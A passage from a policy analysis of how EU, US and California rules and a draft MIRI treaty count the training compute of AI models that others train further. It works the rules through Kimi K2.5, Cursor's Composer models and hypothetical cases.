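A / B = (6 × P × d) / (6 × P × D) = d / D

Because the number of parameters cancels out, a modifier doing ordinary training meets the criterion if it uses more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. The criterion treats large and small models alike, as the Commission intended, but it sets a higher threshold for models trained on more tokens. Kimi K2.5 and SK Telecom's A.X K2 have almost the same number of active parameters, but Moonshot trained its model on about 31 trillion tokens and SK Telecom used about 8.5 trillion. A company that trained A.X K2 on another 5 trillion tokens would become a provider,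 while one that used nearly the same amount of compute to train Kimi K2.5 further would not.

The criterion also depends on who does the training. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the compute test in the final guidelines applies only to downstream companies. In the Commission's view, a model's "lifecycle" begins with its large pre-training run and includes everything its provider does to it afterwards. Moonshot roughly doubled the compute in Kimi K2 to produce Kimi K2.5, but the Commission would probably regard the two as one model. If Cursor had done the same training, the ratio would have been about one and Cursor would have been the provider of a new model.

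### When the modifier does not know the base compute

If the original provider has not disclosed the base compute, and the modifier cannot be expected to know it and cannot estimate it, the European Commission uses a third of a fixed threshold instead of a third of the base compute. For a model with systemic risk, the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, above which the Act presumes a model to be among the most capable. For any other general-purpose model, it is 10^23 FLOP, above which the Commission generally considers a model to be general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text.

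| What the modifier knows about the base model | Added compute that makes it a provider (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Base compute is 6 × 10^24 | More than 2 × 10^24 |
| Base compute unknown, no systemic risk | More than about 3.3 × 10^22 |
| Base compute unknown, systemic risk | More than about 3.3 × 10^24 |

For a base model like Kimi K2.5, not knowing the original training compute therefore lowers the threshold by a factor of sixty. A company could train a model with 32 billion active parameters on about 10 trillion tokens before reaching the higher threshold (the first figure in the table), but on only about 170 billion tokens before reaching the lower one (the second figure).

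Modifiers have good reason to find out the base compute, because the fallback is stricter than the ordinary criterion whenever the base compute exceeds the fixed threshold, as it nearly always will. A modifier can still gain from a high estimate of the base compute, and the Commission accepts a 30% margin of error.

Moonshot has published enough about Kimi K2.5 for Cursor to estimate its training compute, so the fallback would not apply to Composer 2. Training compute may be harder to estimate for other open-weight models. The Act exempts developers of models that are released under a free and open-source licence and do not pose a systemic risk from preparing technical documentation and from giving information to companies that build on those models. These developers must publish the weights and architecture, which reveal the number of parameters, but they might not disclose the number of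 training tokens. The fallback is therefore most likely to apply to the kind of model that other companies can most easily retrain.

### The new provider's duties

For most models, a modifier that becomes a provider has fairly light duties, because Recital 109 limits them to the modification. The modifier can add information about its changes and new data sources to the existing technical documentation, and its copyright policy and data summary need only cover the data it used. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents this limit as a further concession to companies that build on existing models.

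The original provider remains responsible for the base model, and the modifier is responsible for what it added. This resembles the added-compute rule, under which each state records only the training done under its own jurisdiction.

If the original model already posed a systemic risk, however, the European Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The modifier must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and tampering. The modifier could hardly limit this work to its own changes, because tests for dangerous abilities measure the results of all the model's training. These duties are closer to the inheritance rule, under which the modifying state answers for the cumulative compute.

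### Counting towards 10^25 FLOP

Whether a modifier becomes a provider and whether the model poses a systemic risk are separate questions, and the European Commission counts compute differently for each. For models without systemic risk, "training compute" means only the compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. To decide whether a model poses a systemic risk, the Commission compares a broader, cumulative count with 10^25 FLOP.

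The cumulative count covers compute that improves the model's capabilities, including pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. It must also count the compute used to produce any existing weights it started from. It need not count evaluations, failed experiments, the training of separate reward models or, in distillation, the training of the larger model whose outputs the new model learns from.

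Some of these rules would help resolve the doubts about Cursor's published percentages. The count would probably exclude its experiments on Qwen, since they improved Composer 2 only through what the researchers learned. Operations count equally whatever their numerical precision, so Cursor's 8-bit and 4-bit operations would count in full.

| Model | Added compute ÷ base compute | Cumulative compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
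|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | n/a | 6 × 10^24 | No |
| Composer 2 | 3 | 2.4 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Composer 2.5 | About 5.7 | 4 × 10^25 | Yes |

Composer 2 passes both tests even on the lower estimate, in which Cursor added only 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The ratio would then be 1.5 and the total 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which exceeds 10^25 only because Cursor has to count Moonshot's training.

The narrower definition could exclude some of Cursor's compute from the ratio, because generating the attempts that a model learns from in reinforcement learning arguably does not contribute "directly" to updating its parameters. If all of Cursor's 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP went to reinforcement learning and a quarter of that was generation, excluding it would leave 1.35 × 10^25 FLOP and a ratio of 2.25. About eight-ninths of the added compute would have to be excluded to bring Composer 2's ratio down to the one-third threshold.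 The choice of definition could change the result for a modification closer to that threshold. It is also unclear which definition applies when the modification itself takes an ordinary model past 10^25 FLOP.

Composer 2 is such a case. The guidelines' section on modifiers and systemic risk addresses only original models that already pose systemic risk, and Kimi K2.5 is below 10^25 FLOP. Cursor would instead come under the Act's general rule, which requires the provider of a model above 10^25 FLOP to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has passed the threshold or will pass it. Cursor would then also have the Act's duties for models with systemic risk.

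As a provider, Cursor could argue that its model is not among the most advanced despite the compute, and the Commission says it will consider how far the model exceeds the threshold. Cursor could also argue that a model for writing software isn't general-purpose. The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) suggested that this argument could succeed for a model trained only on code, but the final guidelines dropped the example and treat code as a form of text. The argument would also be harder to make for Composer 2, because Cursor started from a general model.

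The two counts leave a gap for bases between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and another company adds 2 × 10^24. The total of 1.1 × 10^25 is above the systemic-risk threshold, but the original model was below it, and the modifier added only 22% of the base compute, too little to make it a provider under the one-third criterion. It is unclear who, if anyone, would have to assess the modified model's systemic risk. The Commission could still decide that the change was significant, because one third is only an indication, but a treaty that borrowed both thresholds would need a clearer rule.

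### Companies outside the EU

The Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, including American companies like Cursor and Chinese ones like Moonshot. A provider based outside the EU generally has to appoint a representative there. The European Commission interprets placing on the market broadly, to include offering a model for download, through an online interface or inside an app. If Cursor offers its coding tool to customers in the EU, it has placed Composer 2 on the market there, even though it has not published the weights.

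Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that keeping a modified model in-house does not necessarily avoid the Act either. The Commission's examples of covered models include one used internally for work that is essential to a service for others or that affects people's rights in the EU. Airbnb's use of customised Qwen models to handle support cases could plausibly qualify, but Airbnb would become a provider through its own training only if that training exceeded the one-third criterion.

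A company can also become a model's provider without training anything. Suppose a developer outside the EU supplies a model to another company outside the EU, which builds it into a product and sells the product in the EU. The Commission would normally consider the developer the model's provider, even if it had never dealt with a European customer. But if the developer has excluded the EU market "in a clear and unequivocal way", including the use of its model in products meant for that market, the company selling the product becomes the provider.

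That company may have added no compute. The limit on duties in recital 109 applies to modifications, so the company would presumably have to document a model that someone else trained, perhaps with little help from the developer. A company that made only a small fine-tune, far below the one-third threshold, would seem to be in a similar position.

This rule is a reasonable way for a market regulator to ensure that someone answers for every model sold in its territory. A similar rule in a compute treaty would be much harder to defend, because a developer could remove its base compute from its own country's ledger by adding a sentence to a licence, even though the training took place on chips that its government could have inspected.

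### Is one third too high?

The Commission's guidelines do not cite an experiment in which models changed significantly at one third. The best-known attempt to derive a figure produced a lower one, 14.4%. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) looked for the smallest increase in compute that would detectably improve a model, in order to separate ordinary fine-tuning from retraining that developers might use to avoid regulation.

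They measured improvement by test loss, which is a model's average error when it predicts text that it has not seen before. Using data from a 2022 paper on a language model called Chinchilla, they estimated that the loss has a standard deviation of about 1%, so a developer would need a reduction of about 2% to be reasonably sure that a model had improved. They took loss to fall in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15, which gives:

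0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

A developer would therefore need 14.4% more compute, which Pistillo and Villalobos rounded up to 15%. For Kimi K2.5, 15% would be 9 × 10^23 FLOP, less than half the EU's threshold. By the same formula, adding a third to a model's compute reduces its loss by about 4.2%, so a modifier can make roughly twice the smallest detectable improvement before becoming a provider under the Commission's criterion.

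The 14.4% is a calculation, though, which Pistillo and Villalobos did not test on fine-tuned models. It may well be too low for general improvement. The formula assumes that more training can reduce all of the loss, but text is partly unpredictable, and the Chinchilla researchers' equation includes an amount of loss that no training removes. In a large model, that amount is most of the total loss, so reducing the total by 2% would take considerably more than 14.4% extra compute.

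For particular skills, 14.4% is probably too high. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves show three families of models in which fine-tuning added less than 10% to the training compute but had a marked effect on test scores, particularly in narrow tasks. They also mention a method that greatly improved performance on some tasks for 0.1% to 1% of the cost of pre-training.

More recent cases also suggest that no single fraction will work well. Cursor's retraining used three times the base model's compute but barely changed the model's score on one public coding test. Removing most of the safeguards from Zhipu's model cost $4,400 and probably took about one two-thousandth of the compute used to train a base model like Kimi K2.5. That amount of compute is far below both 15% and one third, yet the removal significantly changed the model's risk by any ordinary standard.

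The two figures also serve different purposes. The one-third criterion is for deciding when a modifier becomes responsible for a model, whereas Pistillo and Villalobos proposed 15% as the point at which American regulators should start counting fine-tuning towards a reporting threshold in an executive order that has since been revoked. They would also have added up successive rounds of fine-tuning, but the Commission's guidelines contain no such rule for modifiers. If three companies in turn each added 30% to the compute of the model they received, the total would more than double (1.3^3 ≈ 2.2), but none of them would meet the one-third criterion.

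#### The fixed thresholds in the draft

In its April 2025 draft, the European Commission proposed fixed thresholds, much lower than the figures in the current test, for deciding when a developer's changes to its own model produced a distinct one. For the general duties, the threshold was about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, a third of the 10^22 FLOP that the draft used to identify general-purpose models. For the systemic-risk duties, the modification had to change the risk significantly, which the Commission would presume if the modification used more than about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

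The lower figure would have covered a great many outside modifiers if the Commission had applied it to them. With a model the size of Kimi K2.5, a developer reaches 3 × 10^21 FLOP after training on about 16 billion tokens. Stripping the safeguards from Zhipu's model took roughly the same amount of compute. The figure would have covered some dangerous modifications, but also a large number of harmless ones, and more of them as base models grew.

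#### Looking at the kind of change

Some critics would judge a modification by what the modifier does rather than by how much compute it uses. According to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), Hacker and Holweg (2025) treat writing instructions for a model, connecting it to a collection of documents, and minor fine-tuning as insubstantial modifications. They treat extensive fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback, and jailbreaking (getting around a model's safeguards) as substantial.

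This approach handles the $4,400 modification better, because removing safeguards counts as substantial however little it costs. But someone still has to decide which fine-tuning adjustments are minor. A small company could also become a provider if it used human feedback to make a model more polite and offered the result on the market.

The Commission's main reply is that companies need a test they can apply themselves. In the draft, it described capability benchmarks as too immature to identify general-purpose models reliably. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* quotes a Commission spokesperson who called the compute criterion fairly straightforward for companies to check. Pistillo and Villalobos favour a fairly high threshold for a similarly practical reason. At the end of 2024, the website Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions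 of Meta's Llama models alone, far more than a regulator could follow.

The Commission's division of responsibility for systemic risk also has some logic. The Commission argues that the original provider can't foresee the effects of very large modifications, which implies that it can foresee the effects of many smaller ones. The provider of a model that poses a systemic risk has to assess that risk throughout the model's lifecycle, and could reasonably be expected to consider that users may remove the safeguards. The division works less well for a base model like Kimi K2.5, which was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. Unless the Commission designates it as a systemic-risk model on other grounds, neither Moonshot nor a company that makes a small modification has a duty to assess such risks.

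One third of the original compute seems a defensible threshold for extra paperwork, but a poor guide to whether a modification has made a model dangerous. The Commission appears to want some flexibility, since its guidelines describe the criterion as indicative and require a case-by-case assessment. In its FAQ, the Commission is more definite, telling companies that they become providers specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute. A company that removed a model's safeguards with very little compute could fairly point to the FAQ if the Commission later called it a provider.

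### The rules in 2026

The one-third criterion appears to still apply after the EU revised the AI Act in the summer of 2026. The amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, mainly delays rules for high-risk AI systems and bans some uses. *EU AI Act News* (2026), from the law firm Mayer Brown, lists no change for companies that modify general-purpose models. The European Commission's publication page for its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) dates them to July 18, 2025, although Mayer Brown gives 2026 dates, which might suggest a new version.

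The Commission expects to revise the criterion eventually. It acknowledged in the guidelines, which came out eight months before Composer 2, that few modifications would meet the criterion at the time, and described it as mainly "forward-looking".

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since August 2, 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, describes its new powers to evaluate models, restrict their availability and impose fines. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports on a set of answers from the AI Office, the Commission department responsible for the rules. The office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those discussions prove insufficient. The same document discusses how responsibility may shift with the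 extent of a modification and with who controls the resulting system.

The Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It does not seem to have announced any case about whether a modifier had become a provider, so neither the one-third criterion nor the fallback has faced a challenge in court. Companies near the threshold may remain uncertain about their status for some time. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules under which various investigative steps would restart that period, up to a maximum of ten years.

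### From companies to countries

A compute treaty could reuse several parts of this system, including the fallback for an unknown base and the requirement to count the compute behind inherited weights. But the Commission has never had to divide compute between countries. If Kimi K2.5 and Composer 2 are both on the EU market, Moonshot is the provider of Kimi K2.5, Cursor is the provider of Composer 2, and Moonshot's 6 × 10^24 FLOP counts toward the cumulative total for both models. This double-counting does no harm because the Commission never adds the totals together. The United States and China also have no obligations to the EU based on how much their companies train. The companies themselves take on extra duties when a model passes 10^25 FLOP, but passing it does not make the training unlawful.

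The EU's authority also comes from the sale or use of a model in its market, wherever the training took place. If a company in Singapore retrained a Chinese model on rented chips in the United States and sold the result in France, the Commission would need to identify only the company. The parties to a treaty would have to decide which country's ledger should include the training, and they could not infer that from the company's status as a provider in France.

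## How have American rules treated compute inherited from someone else's model?

American officials and legislators have written at least three sets of rules on models that a second developer trains further, and only one is in force. The Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, an export control, in January 2025 and formally rescinded it in November 2026. California's governor vetoed a state bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. A narrower California law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Like the EU's AI Act, all three place duties on companies, and none divides compute between countries.

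The three rules would treat the same model differently. Suppose a foreign developer trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and publishes it, and a company in California adds 3 × 10^25 FLOP and keeps the new weights secret. The main threshold in all three rules is 10^26 operations. Neither developer used that much, but together they used 1.1 × 10^26.

### The AI Diffusion Rule (rescinded)

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained with 10^26 or more operations. The bureau, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, would normally have refused a licence for any destination outside a list of favoured countries such as Japan and the United Kingdom. It did not restrict the export of open-weight models because it judged that, for the time being, the benefits of publishing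 them outweighed the risks.

The bureau therefore needed a rule for closed models that companies build from open ones. It wanted to leave room for ordinary fine-tuning, so it exempted these models unless the additional training exceeded a limit:

limit = the higher of 2.5 × 10^25 and 0.25 × N

N is the number of operations a developer using the most efficient published methods would need to match the most advanced published model on a range of common benchmarks. The percentage therefore does not depend on which model the company modified.

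Descriptions of this test vary. The bureau's introduction to the rule gives the fixed amount as 2 × 10^25, but the notes to 4E091, the control list's entry for model weights, give 2.5 × 10^25. The second figure would have bound exporters, and it makes more sense because it is a quarter of the 10^26 threshold. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes the percentage as a share of the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model. That is close, but the notes refer to the operations needed to match that model, which could be far fewer if its developer trained it inefficiently.

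Suppose the foreign base in the example is the best published model and matching it would take 8 × 10^25 operations. A quarter of that is 2 × 10^25, which is less than the fixed amount, so the fixed amount is the limit. The company added 3 × 10^25, which is over the limit, so it loses the exemption. The rule then counts all of the training, including the foreign developer's, because its definition of "operations" covers pre-training and any later training, regardless of who performed it. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 is over the main threshold, so the company would have needed a licence to export the weights.

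If the company had added 2.4 × 10^25 instead, it could have freely exported a model with a cumulative total of 1.04 × 10^26. This rule has the same sudden jump as the other threshold rules discussed earlier.

The result could also change if a third developer published a much better open model. If matching that model would take 2 × 10^26 operations, the limit would rise to 5 × 10^25 and the Californian company's model would become exempt. It would also be exempt for a second reason, because the bureau did not control any closed model trained with fewer than N operations. The bureau reasoned that nobody has a motive to steal a closed model when a better one is free to download. Casper and colleagues gave a similar reason for leaving open resources out of a developer's compute total.

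Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* notes that the export control covered only closed derivatives. A company that published its modified weights was exempt, however much training it had added. This exemption may be tolerable in an export control, which exists to keep secret weights from certain recipients. In a treaty that capped training, the same exemption would cover the models that other countries can most easily build on.

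The rule went further than the EU's guidelines on compute inherited through data. A developer can train a new model on text generated by another model without holding that model's weights. If more than 10% of the training operations used unpublished data from a single such model, the developer had to count the operations that generated the data. If the generating model's weights were also unpublished, the developer also had to count the operations used to train that model, which the EU's cumulative count leaves out.

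The bureau added that developers should not count any training operation more than once. In its example, model A helps to train models B and C, which both help to train D. A's training counts only once towards D's total. This prevents double counting within one model's history, but it would not stop two finished models built on the same base, such as Composer 2 and Composer 2.5, from each counting that base's compute.

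Neither Composer model would have needed a licence, since even the larger total, 4 × 10^25, is less than half the main threshold.

### SB 1047 (vetoed)

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models, which it called covered models, to take precautions against catastrophic misuse. An analysis for a State Assembly committee describes a draft in which fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations created a new covered model. According to *Guide to SB 1047*, by the blogger thezvi, a later version still used that figure to determine when a fine-tuned model stopped counting as a derivative of the original. That version also let a new state board adjust the thresholds.

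The Californian company in the example added exactly 3 × 10^25 FLOP, but the fine-tuning provision would not have applied because the foreign base was below 10^26 and so was not a covered model. This would have been true even if the company had added 9 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the base itself had used. California would have had to argue that the finished model was itself "trained" with more than 10^26 operations, including those performed abroad. The EU's guidelines have a similar gap for base models just below the systemic-risk threshold.

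### SB 53 (in force)

SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. A "frontier developer" must publish a report on each new frontier model at release and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

Whether the Californian company is a frontier developer depends on two definitions that are hard to reconcile. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a database of AI laws, reproduces the law's text, which defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run, later training such as fine-tuning, and any other "material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". But a frontier developer is a person who has trained, or started to train, such a model and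 who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power on it to meet the same specification.

| Reading of SB 53 | Compute counted for the company (FLOP) | Is it a frontier developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited compute counts | 8 × 10^25 + 3 × 10^25 = 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Only the company's own compute counts | 3 × 10^25 | No |

The argument for counting inherited compute is that the definition of a developer refers back to the definition of a model, which includes the original training run without specifying who carried it out. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* treats the 10^26 threshold as cumulative. That is a natural reading of the clause on models, but it doesn't settle which compute counts for the developer.

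The argument for counting only the company's own compute is that someone who downloads weights has not, in ordinary English, used the computing power that produced them. The definition also requires that the person trained a frontier model, so the words about what "the person has used" would add very little if inherited compute counted, and courts generally try to give every phrase in a statute some effect.

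The second reading seems somewhat stronger, but it has the awkward result that the finished model is a frontier model with no frontier developer. The model has 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP behind it, but the foreign developer used only 8 × 10^25 and the Californian company only 3 × 10^25. A court could avoid this by deciding that "the original training run" means a run by the same developer. The model would then not be a frontier model, and a company could stay outside the law's scope by starting from someone else's weights.

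Because SB 53 sets no minimum for the added training, counting inherited compute could make a small firm a frontier developer even if it adds very little. If the foreign base model had used 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, a firm that fine-tuned it with 10^21 could qualify and have to publish a report on the result. The word "material" suggests that some changes are too minor to count, but the law does not specify which, whereas SB 1047 and the AI Diffusion Rule both set a numerical threshold.

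#### Who has to report a modified model?

A frontier developer must also publish a report when it releases "a substantially modified version" of an existing frontier model. The blog post *More on SB 53* asks whether this applies when an unconnected third party modifies the model. The original developer might never hear of the change, or might be unable to get the information it needed for a new report. If it had published the weights, it might not know who modified them.

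The worry about the original developer is probably overstated. The duty arises on "deploying" the modified version, which means making it available to others, and a developer that released only the original has not done that. But the post is right that the law does not mention third parties. If the original developer has no duty and the modifier is not a frontier developer, nobody has to report on the modified model.

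SB 53 partly lets large developers decide what "substantially modified" means. Each must explain in its published plan how it decides whether a change is big enough to require a new report. Two developers could therefore make the same change to similar models and disagree about whether it requires a new report.

California may still clarify how it treats inherited compute. By January 1, 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must assess whether the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer" need updating. It must consider whether developers can tell before training whether the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Both are hard when inherited compute counts and the base model's developer has not published its compute figures. The department can only recommend changes to the legislature.

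### Fixed and relative thresholds

SB 1047's limit on added compute was a fixed number, the EU's one-third criterion is a share of the base model's compute, and the AI Diffusion Rule combined a fixed number with a share of another quantity. The table shows how much compute a modifier could add under each before its legal position changed. It assumes that the base is the most advanced published model and that matching it would take as much compute as its developer used. A modifier could add well over the AI Diffusion Rule's limit of 2.5 × 10^25 operations to a base as small as Kimi K2.5 without needing a licence, because the rule controlled only models whose total training compute was at least 10^26 operations.

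| Base compute (FLOP) | EU guidelines | AI Diffusion Rule | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10^24 (Kimi K2.5) | 2 × 10^24 | 9.4 × 10^25 | Provision does not apply |
| 8 × 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | Provision does not apply |
| 10^27 | 3.3 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 |

A modifier starting from a 10^27 FLOP model could add about eleven times as much compute under the EU's criterion as under SB 1047. SB 1047's limit of 3 × 10^25 FLOP would be only 3% of the original model's compute, but a training run of that size is very large whatever the starting point. It is more than Cursor added to make Composer 2, and the parties to a treaty meant to limit large training runs would presumably want to record it.

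A fixed threshold also lets a modifier use its own records instead of relying on a foreign developer's figures for the base model. Its weakness is that the same number of operations costs less and produces a better model as hardware and training methods improve. SB 1047 addressed this by letting a board change the number. In a treaty, the parties would have to agree to each change or delegate that power.

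The reference amount in the AI Diffusion Rule, N, adjusted automatically and didn't reward companies for exaggerating the compute in a particular base model. But calculating N meant choosing benchmarks and estimating how much compute an efficient developer would need. The bureau gave much of this work to the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, and said that N should not fall when training methods improved, so that exporters could rely on it. Rival governments would find it much harder to agree on N. A state could also raise the allowance for everyone, including its own companies, by encouraging one of its developers to publish a stronger model.

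The same rule had another 25% test, which did depend on the base model. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces the conditions for data-centre operators with the bureau's advance approval. These operators needed further permission to train controlled models in most countries, or for customers based there. They did not need it to fine-tune an existing controlled model using at most 25% of the original's training operations. For a model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations, that would have allowed 10^26 operations of fine-tuning, enough to train a new controlled model from scratch.

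### Jurisdiction through the chips

SB 53's definitions start from the person who trains a model and do not mention where the chips are or who made them. The AI Diffusion Rule also used hardware as a basis for regulating models, through a foreign direct product rule. Such rules extend American export law to goods made abroad with American technology. The United States already had one for advanced chips, and in January 2025 the bureau wrote another for model weights.

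The rule treated a data centre as a factory, with the chips as "major components" and the weights as the product. Suppose a Brazilian company trained a closed model in Brazil with 10^26 operations on Nvidia chips. If the chips were subject to American export law, so were the weights, and the company might have needed an American licence to send them to India.

Further training did not remove a model from American jurisdiction. According to a note to the rule, the rule covers foreign-made weights that someone has fine-tuned or otherwise modified. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that using other hardware for the further training would make no difference. If an Indian company had fine-tuned the Brazilian model on Chinese chips, the resulting model would still have been under American jurisdiction.

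The rule was less clear about the opposite case, in which a developer did almost all of the training on Chinese chips and only the last stage on Nvidia's. It set no minimum share for the American-controlled hardware, so a short fine-tune might have been enough to bring the whole model under American law. None of this applied to published weights, so Kimi K2.5 would have been exempt whatever chips Moonshot had used.

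Jurisdiction over hardware suits a government that wants to stop weights from spreading, because there are few suppliers of advanced chips and many developers. But it would be a strange basis for a compute ledger, because the bureau had found that many foreign developers of advanced models used chips made with American technology. If a state had to answer for all the training it claimed the power to control, the American ledger could include large training runs in dozens of countries. American officials presumably wanted the power to control that training without having to count it in their ledger.

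The bureau never used this power. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, noted that the rule was still legally in effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) rescinded it on November 19, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), the rescission removed entry 4E091, so the foreign direct product rule for weights no longer applies to anything. The bureau kept the worldwide reach of the equivalent rule for chips.

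The November rule also introduced a control on rented computing power. The bureau had long treated such rentals as outside export law, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold for significant computing power is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which could perform about 10^25 FLOP in a year at 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second each.

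This control applies equally to retraining and training from scratch, and does not count the compute in any base model. If a Chinese company wanted to retrain an American open-weight model in a large Malaysian data centre, the chip supplier could need a licence because of where the customer is based. If a Californian company retrained a Chinese model in the same building, the new control on rented computing would not apply, and it would still be unclear under SB 53's two definitions whether the Chinese developer's compute counted.

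## What do draft treaties say about training existing models further?

A compute treaty would put duties on governments, unlike the European and American rules. The drafts so far come from researchers and campaigners. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the international proposals as conceptual or at an early stage of negotiation. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them and lists only one with a numerical threshold for banning further training of an existing model.

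One draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers expect superintelligent AI built with present methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt large-scale training, perhaps for decades, while letting people keep using existing models. The draft has fifteen articles with a commentary on each, and is detailed enough to work out how it would treat a model like Composer 2.

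### Three limits on training

The draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters. This includes pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

The draft defines post-training as a training run that takes place after a model's pre-training, and also as "any training performed on an AI created before this Agreement entered into force". The second part matters for a company like Cursor, which began by continuing the pre-training of Kimi K2.5 on code. Under a looser definition, Cursor could have called that phase pre-training and claimed a higher limit, but the draft counts all training on models that predate the agreement as post-training.

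The last column of the table shows how many tokens a developer could use to train a model with 32 billion active parameters, like Kimi K2.5, before reaching each of the three limits.

| Limit | FLOP | Effect of exceeding it | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored Threshold | 10^22 | The run needs advance reporting, approval and monitoring | 52 billion |
| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10^23 | The draft prohibits the run if it is post-training | 520 billion |
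| Strict Threshold | 10^24 | The draft prohibits any training run | 5.2 trillion |

Developers must count the operations they performed or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. Cursor therefore could not have lowered its total by using 8-bit and 4-bit formats.

Under Article IV, each party agrees not to conduct training runs above these limits and "to not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to conduct them. The draft does not define "jurisdiction", and the article does not mention who released the base model or where it came from. If a company within American jurisdiction retrains a Chinese model above the limits, the United States must stop the run. China has no duty to prevent it merely because Moonshot published the weights. Any party that discovered the run, including China, would have to report it to the coalition's technical body.

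Training runs that exceed the monitored threshold but are not prohibited need permission. The government must report the run before it starts, provide the training code and an estimate of the compute, and give the technical body supervised access to the data. Inspectors from the United States and China, both present at the site, must then approve the run in writing, and either can refuse. The developer may use only techniques on an approved list.

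MIRI's researchers contributed to another version of the text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has the same definition of post-training and the same numerical limits, but an international agency would review the reports. A run could go ahead if the agency did not respond within 30 days, though the agency could extend that deadline. Most companies would presumably find this process easier than persuading two rival governments.

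Scher and colleagues give a practical reason for regulating modification separately. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had published the weights of many of them. A treaty cannot feasibly stop people from using those models, but it can stop large modifications, because these take a lot of computation. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window*, a later MIRI paper, that the weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte and that nobody can reliably prove that every copy of a model is gone. Barnett also notes that training a frontier model can take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, whereas running it takes only a few.

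### Composer 2 and smaller modifications

The next table shows how the draft would apply to the training already described if the treaty had taken effect after each base model was trained but before it was trained further.

| Training of an existing model | Added compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the post-training limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a model's safeguards for $4,400 | 3 × 10^21 | 0.03 | No report needed |
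| Fine-tuning Kimi K2.5 on 100 billion tokens | 2 × 10^22 | 0.2 | Report and approval |
| Moonshot turning Kimi K2 into Kimi K2.5 | 3 × 10^24 | 30 | Prohibited |
| Cursor making Composer 2 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 180 | Prohibited |
| Cursor making Composer 2.5 | 3.4 × 10^25 | 340 | Prohibited |

The doubts about Cursor's percentages don't affect whether the training of Composer 2 exceeded the limits. Even if the company added only 9 × 10^24 FLOP to make the model, that is 90 times the post-training limit and nine times the limit for any training run.

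The MIRI draft also applies the same rules to a model's original developer as to everyone else. In the European Commission's view, Moonshot's work on Kimi K2.5 was probably a later stage of Kimi K2's lifecycle. Under the MIRI draft, that work would have been a prohibited post-training run, and China would have had to stop it.

### What happens to the base compute

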